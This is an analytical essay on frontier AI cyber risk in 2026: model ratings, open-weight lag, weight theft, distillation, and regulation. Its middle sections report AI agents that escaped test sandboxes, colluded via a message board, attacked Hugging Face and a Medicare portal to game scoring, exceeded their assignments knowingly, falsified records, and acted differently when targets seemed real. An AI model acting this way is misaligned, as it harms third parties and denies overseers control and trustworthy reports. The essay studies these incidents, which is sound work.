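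On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for its forthcoming model, Astra. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first Critical rating for cyber. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

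OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, but the decision to release it depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and OpenAI judged that it had reduced that risk enough. It planned to give Astra's strongest cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a restricted service called Daybreak Blue.

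It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. Its framework says the company will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework also says OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios. After its two-week training pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That satisfies the rule if those controls count as the required safeguards, but the framework lets OpenAI decide whether they do.

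The published evidence on Astra's safeguards is encouraging but comes from OpenAI. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of eight unrelated methods had an 8.5 per cent chance of working, trying them all would give an attacker about an even chance of getting past the refusals. The attacker would still face OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring. A company that notices the early failures can restrict or ban the account before an attempt succeeds.

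OpenAI also had to guard against Astra breaking into systems without anyone asking it to. In simulated tests that offered models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. As an extra precaution, automated monitors can stop a task if Astra appears to exceed its permissions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for software that connects directly to the model, the task stops.

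### Whether warnings double as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, a specialist dismisses Anthropic's warnings as hype that lets the company frighten people and present itself as their protector. Anthropic replies that Project Glasswing gives developers time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them, and cites the thousands of flaws its partners have found.

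Restricted access probably attracted attention to Mythos Preview, but that doesn't make the flaws it found less real, and independent security firms confirmed most of the sample they checked. Cloudflare's chief security officer, whose company had early access, was more measured than either side. Gizmodo reports that he found the model similar to other AI tools for finding flaws, except that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

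Warnings can also cost a company money. Anthropic had spent months telling officials and the public how dangerous its strongest model could be if misused. When officials heard that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, they barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut the models off for all its customers to comply. The company then had to argue that the abilities in the Amazon report were ordinary. That argument is consistent with its warnings, because they concerned the model without safeguards. But the public had to rely largely on Anthropic for both the warnings and the later argument, and the company had a financial interest in each. The simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, are better evidence of what Mythos Preview can do.

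## How capability gets beyond the firm's control

Filters, vetting and bans work only while people have to reach a model through its developer's servers. Dangerous capability can get past these controls if another developer publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, a thief copies the model's files, or a competitor trains its own system on the model's answers. The model may also break out of the developer's network during testing.

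### Open-weight release

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model, so a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

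AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and their safeguards barely hindered it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, xAI and Google can fix their models, while Zhipu cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

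Cost does little to limit who can use these models. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. It takes longer before people can run such models at home, where no one can see how they are used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

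### How far open models lag

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model and finding how much earlier a closed model performed as well.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

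The May figure is an average for the months since January 2026. Epoch AI also expresses it as 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's headline range for the lag behind frontier models combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on that simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier. The range therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

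AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it concludes that the gap has narrowed. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range. The two organisations use different tests, and their figures do not show whether the gap is still closing.

Even if open models lag frontier models by only a few months, there is still a real difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a frontier model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. If open models follow the same path 4 to 7 months later, the longest tasks they can handle will be about 36 to 55 per cent of the length that frontier models can handle at the same time.

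On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, by analyzing security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Even people who install every update immediately are exposed until the fix reaches them.

### What a firm gains by withholding a model

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models. How much of it they can use depends on how long the repairs take:

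*days to spare = lag − days to choose partners − days to find flaws − days to fix them − days to install the fixes*

In the invented cases below, choosing partners takes 20 days and finding the flaws takes 30. A month counts as 30 days.

| Invented case | Days needed in all | Days to spare, 4-month lag | Days to spare, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 14 days, installation 3 | 67 | 53 | 143 |
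| Fix takes 90 days, installation 30 | 170 | −50 | 40 |
| Fix takes 90 days, factory updates once a year | 505 | −385 | −295 |

A browser company might finish patching its software well before a comparable open model appears. For an organization in between, withholding the model works if the open model takes seven months to appear, but not if it takes four. A factory needs other protection, such as disconnecting its equipment from the internet.

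Once an open model has caught up, withholding a model does little to stop attackers, who can use the open one, but it still keeps the model from legitimate users. The published lags may understate how long open models would take to match a restricted model, because they mostly concern models that the public could use. Competitors can learn from a public model's answers, but they have much less to copy from a model that only vetted customers can use. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

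A lag of a few months would help less in biology than in cybersecurity. Developers can fix a software flaw in weeks, but vaccines and hospital capacity take longer, and the new US rules on DNA screening do not take full effect until October 2027. AISI tested only cyber abilities and says its results do not support conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

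### The case for openness

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the records of the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

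Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need a model that will handle attack material. A commercial developer could meet much of that need by vetting investigators before an emergency, although some victims would still not want to send the developer their stolen passwords. The episode is weaker evidence for publishing models with the most dangerous capabilities, since the model that helped was several months behind the most advanced ones.

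Openness has other benefits that vetting cannot provide. Users can adapt an open model to their own work and keep their data private, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

Another argument for publishing weights is that it limits the concentration of power, which Bengio lists among the main dangers of advanced AI. The June order against Fable 5 showed how much can depend on one company and one government, since customers around the world lost the model on the same day. Nobody could have switched off an open model like that. But publishing weights spreads the use of AI more than the ability to build it. Training the next model still costs more than most organisations can pay, and users depend on a few developers continuing to publish.

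### Theft of model weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use them as freely as someone who downloaded an open model, without waiting for open models to catch up. The developer might not notice the theft. If the thief posted the weights online, anyone could download them. Something similar happened in 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta shared the model with approved researchers.

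RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways attackers might gain access to a model's weights. It proposes five security levels, each of which should stop more capable attackers than the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
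| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

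The companies' own commitments have been well below that. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That is close to SL3, without full protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that reached its first dangerous levels in biology or cyber, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These were targets, set before the much stronger models of 2026.

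By these standards, a terrorist group would probably fail to steal a frontier model, but a determined state might succeed. Premise 3 of the strategic argument concerns non-state actors, so theft matters to that premise mainly if a state steals the weights and then shares, sells or loses them, or if an employee takes them.

Model weights are large files, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. If the company limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to 1 megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. The limit would not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

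Expensive security can fail through carelessness. Shazhaev (2026), in *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, describes how Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March 2026. Five days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Both leaks happened without an attack, though neither included model weights, which companies guard more closely.

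### Distillation and resale

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and gives figures for five of them.

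| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The figure of 151 million exchanges is for Alibaba alone, and the total for the five companies is about 190 million. Daily averages are a better comparison because Anthropic counted the companies' exchanges over different periods. Not every exchange extracted new material, either. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

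In these cases, outsiders obtain a large number of the model's answers and, where the safeguards fail, its written reasoning. A student model trained on this material does not become a copy of the teacher, and its developer still needs a capable model to train and the computing power to train it. But Anthropic says its own experiments found that distillation from a frontier model can help another model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

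Shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, the open model that later produced the Firefox attacks, Zhipu ran a distillation campaign to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. It first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up on it because the safeguards made the results worse. It then switched to another American company's top model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. It is unknown how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from this campaign and how much from Zhipu's own work.

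Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the public cannot use. This supports the idea that a withheld model stays ahead for longer. To protect its public models, the company now looks for patterns of extraction across accounts, shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning and can ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

Resale, by contrast, lets people use the model itself. Intermediaries sell access to customers Anthropic would refuse, often using stolen payment details or digital keys. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer's filters still check each request, but the company is mistaken about who is sending it, which undermines any safeguard that relies on vetting customers.

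Some customers did not know that they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. One of those customers, probably someone connected with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Some resellers also keep the conversations and sell them to other developers as training data for distillation.

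Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and so has a commercial reason to want them shut out. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that a US intelligence advisory has named six Chinese firms and that Beijing rejects the claims. The advisory gives some support to Anthropic's general account but does not confirm the company's counts.

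### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July break-in began during an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

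No one told the agents to attack anyone. Some of their tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted.

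The harm was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

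| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
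| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

The victim announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not realize how important the message board was, although another team had seen agents use one weeks before. The company's monitoring produced warnings, but the company failed to handle them properly.

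Wijk and colleagues had better access than outsiders usually get, including more than 1,000 complete records of agents' work, but they had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and in about 7 per cent of those they evaluated, agents had falsified some of what the record showed. The falsification was small in scale, but an investigator who depends on such records needs another way to check them.

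### Breaches during outside testing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during tests involving an outside company's environment, then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs. The targets should have been fictional, but someone had set up the test wrongly. The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

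Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had not noticed either until it looked. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during outside testing.

### A risk that needs no attacker

The earlier formula for expected attacks depends on how many people are able and willing to attack. Neither number matters here:

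*expected breakouts per year = test runs per year × chance that a run leads to a breakout*

The objection that few people intend to cause serious harm therefore does not apply to this risk. Vetting, bans and the threat of punishment do not help either, because the user is the developer itself and its purpose is legitimate. Isolation, close monitoring and staff with the authority to stop a run do help.

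Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company making a million runs a year would expect about 21 breakouts. The rate is only illustrative, because faults in a test can affect many runs at once, and OpenAI's agents made one another more dangerous by sharing what they found. Still, it shows why a company cannot rely on such behaviour being rare. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that with current systems, AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve this.

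OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for how they responded. OpenAI published a detailed account, let outside investigators in and paused some of its training, and Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had reported. But both companies learned of the breaches late and needed someone else's disclosure to understand, or even look for, what their own models had done.

The breaches also show that a company can decide not to release a model and still fail to contain it. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The company tested it with reduced safeguards, in a research network with weaker protection than its public service.

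OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If they lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, they would do so between November 2026 and February 2027. People could then run agents with these abilities on their own machines, without a security team to notice when the agents attacked someone.

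## What governments can see and compel today

Governments depend on AI firms for most of what they know about frontier models, including when something has gone wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and no official knew until the company sent an email in September. Hugging Face did notice when other OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July. Some governments have begun to demand this information by law, but the laws differ widely in whom they cover and what they require.

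### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, where it found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password and read some non-public files.

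The delay drew more criticism than the damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | At least 29 |
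| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 5 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 97 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about this but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Officials were not quick either. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. Officials took the website offline five days after the email arrived. Nobody had involved Australia's new AI Safety Institute by the ninth day, when an aide to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had.

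Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it should have done so sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only by searching the records of billions of agent runs. By the time of the hearing, its review of such incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day. A government can search its own servers for intruders, but it does not hold a company's records of what its agents were doing.

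An official briefing in September concluded that the breach had no regulatory implications. The Australian government is now considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when the company had not yet noticed the breach.

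### What the testing institutes may examine

Testing lets governments learn about a model before anything goes wrong. Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models, sometimes before release. Neither can block a release by itself, and neither has a legal right to demand access to a closed model. They rely on agreements with developers, so developers can decide which version they get, how long they have it and which safeguards are switched off for them.

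Developers have reasons to cooperate. A good result from a government laboratory convinces customers more than the company's own tests do, and some officials know classified facts about weapons that the company does not. But a developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse testing, or offer the model too late for the result to affect the launch. AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, so governments have the freest access to these models, but they are also the hardest for governments to withdraw.

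According to Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, the British government gave it an extra £120 million, or about $160 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compares the whole funding package with Anthropic's operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year. AISI's increase is little more than 1 per cent of those expenses. AISI does not need a developer's budget, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it competes with developers for the same few specialists.

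The October package also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. According to the government's announcement, as it appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, this is largely credits for using their own models, along with special access to them and, in Anthropic's case, technical support. The companies set the price of those credits, so £200 million may overstate what the offer costs them.

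The lab will be an independent non-profit and will not regulate AI companies, which limits the conflict of interest. Its scientists could do useful work with models they could not otherwise afford. But they will depend on suppliers whose products contribute to the risk they study, and a supplier could withdraw its support. Staff also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI.

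### Binding rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

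The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation, with access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

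The details on cyber and biological risk are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

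California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

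SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each company writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this.

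New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
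| Enforcement begins | August 2026 for these models | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a large developer, one penalty is about a thousand times the other. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. At that rate, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be almost $1 billion. A small fine can still matter if a company fears the publicity or lawsuits that might follow, but it would not change the outcome of the liability example, in which a harmful release earned $2 billion.

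None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report an incident like the Medicare break-in. California's list of reportable incidents covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that increase that risk. An agent quietly reading a few government files probably fits none of these categories. Reporting under the EU code covers only serious breaches, and the Act generally exempts research on models not yet on the market. The most worrying incidents of 2026 involved internal models and tests, so this exemption could exclude the cases officials would most want to know about.

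The state laws also require companies to assess biological risk but do little else about it. The new federal DNA synthesis rules apply to buyers with federal research funding, not to AI developers.

### The White House accord and the new Congress

The United States has no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it mostly tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order imposes no obligations on private parties. The firm adds that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter if someone sues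 after an accident.

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set:

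- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for stopping models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its controls.
- By the same January date, each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

These dates are sooner than most legislation could take effect, and the commitment on unexpected access addresses what happened to Hugging Face and Medicare. But the companies will choose their own auditors, who may start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets the accounting rules and auditors can be punished for a false report. A company that missed the accord's deadlines would not be fined, though it would be embarrassed and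 might anger the president.

Congress may go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The original bill would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan proposed changes on 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Her version would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

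Voters appear to want action. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, though, so some of those voters may have been angry about a data centre's electricity use and had no view on biological weapons. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

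### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government buys AI as well as overseeing it. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes.

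Hegseth used two laws. One, a defence procurement statute, keeps risky suppliers out of contracts for military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), could extend the exclusion to civilian agencies. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain |
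| 3 March | Hegseth issued the formal FASCSA decision |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under the procurement statute |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the FASCSA designation |
| 27 August | The California court set aside the procurement designation |
| 25 September | The Washington court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one |
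| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urged the court to refuse |

The California court held that the procurement statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith is not an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

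FASCSA's definition is broader and includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the restrictions therefore remain in force despite Anthropic's victory in California, and that agencies might use the same reasoning against other American suppliers.

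The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). This concern is serious, because an army could discover during a battle that a supplier has ruled out what it is trying to do. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else. The designation also stops its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

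Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This probably overstates the ruling's effect, since the Pentagon has no obvious reason to object to filters that stop terrorists. But the ruling gives an administration a way to punish a company for restricting the government's own use of its AI. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

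In March the administration penalised Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model, and in June it suspended Fable 5 because the restrictions seemed too easy to bypass. The two actions are consistent, because the first concerned what the military may do with a model and the second what outsiders might do. But a company that watched both could reasonably conclude that its relations with officials matter as much as its safeguards.

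### Lobbying for and against rules

Companies also put pressure on governments, but they want different things. Anthropic supported SB 53 before California adopted it. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In 2025, Leading the Future, whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million to support candidates who prefer lighter rules.

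The industry has put much of its effort into replacing state laws with a single federal one. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that differing state definitions and requirements burden small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both views in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

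Schruers has a point about definitions, but a shared national standard is not the same as a ban on state rules. If Congress banned state rules and set a weak standard, companies would have one rulebook but the public would have less protection. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 rests on the association's own assumptions, mostly about extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

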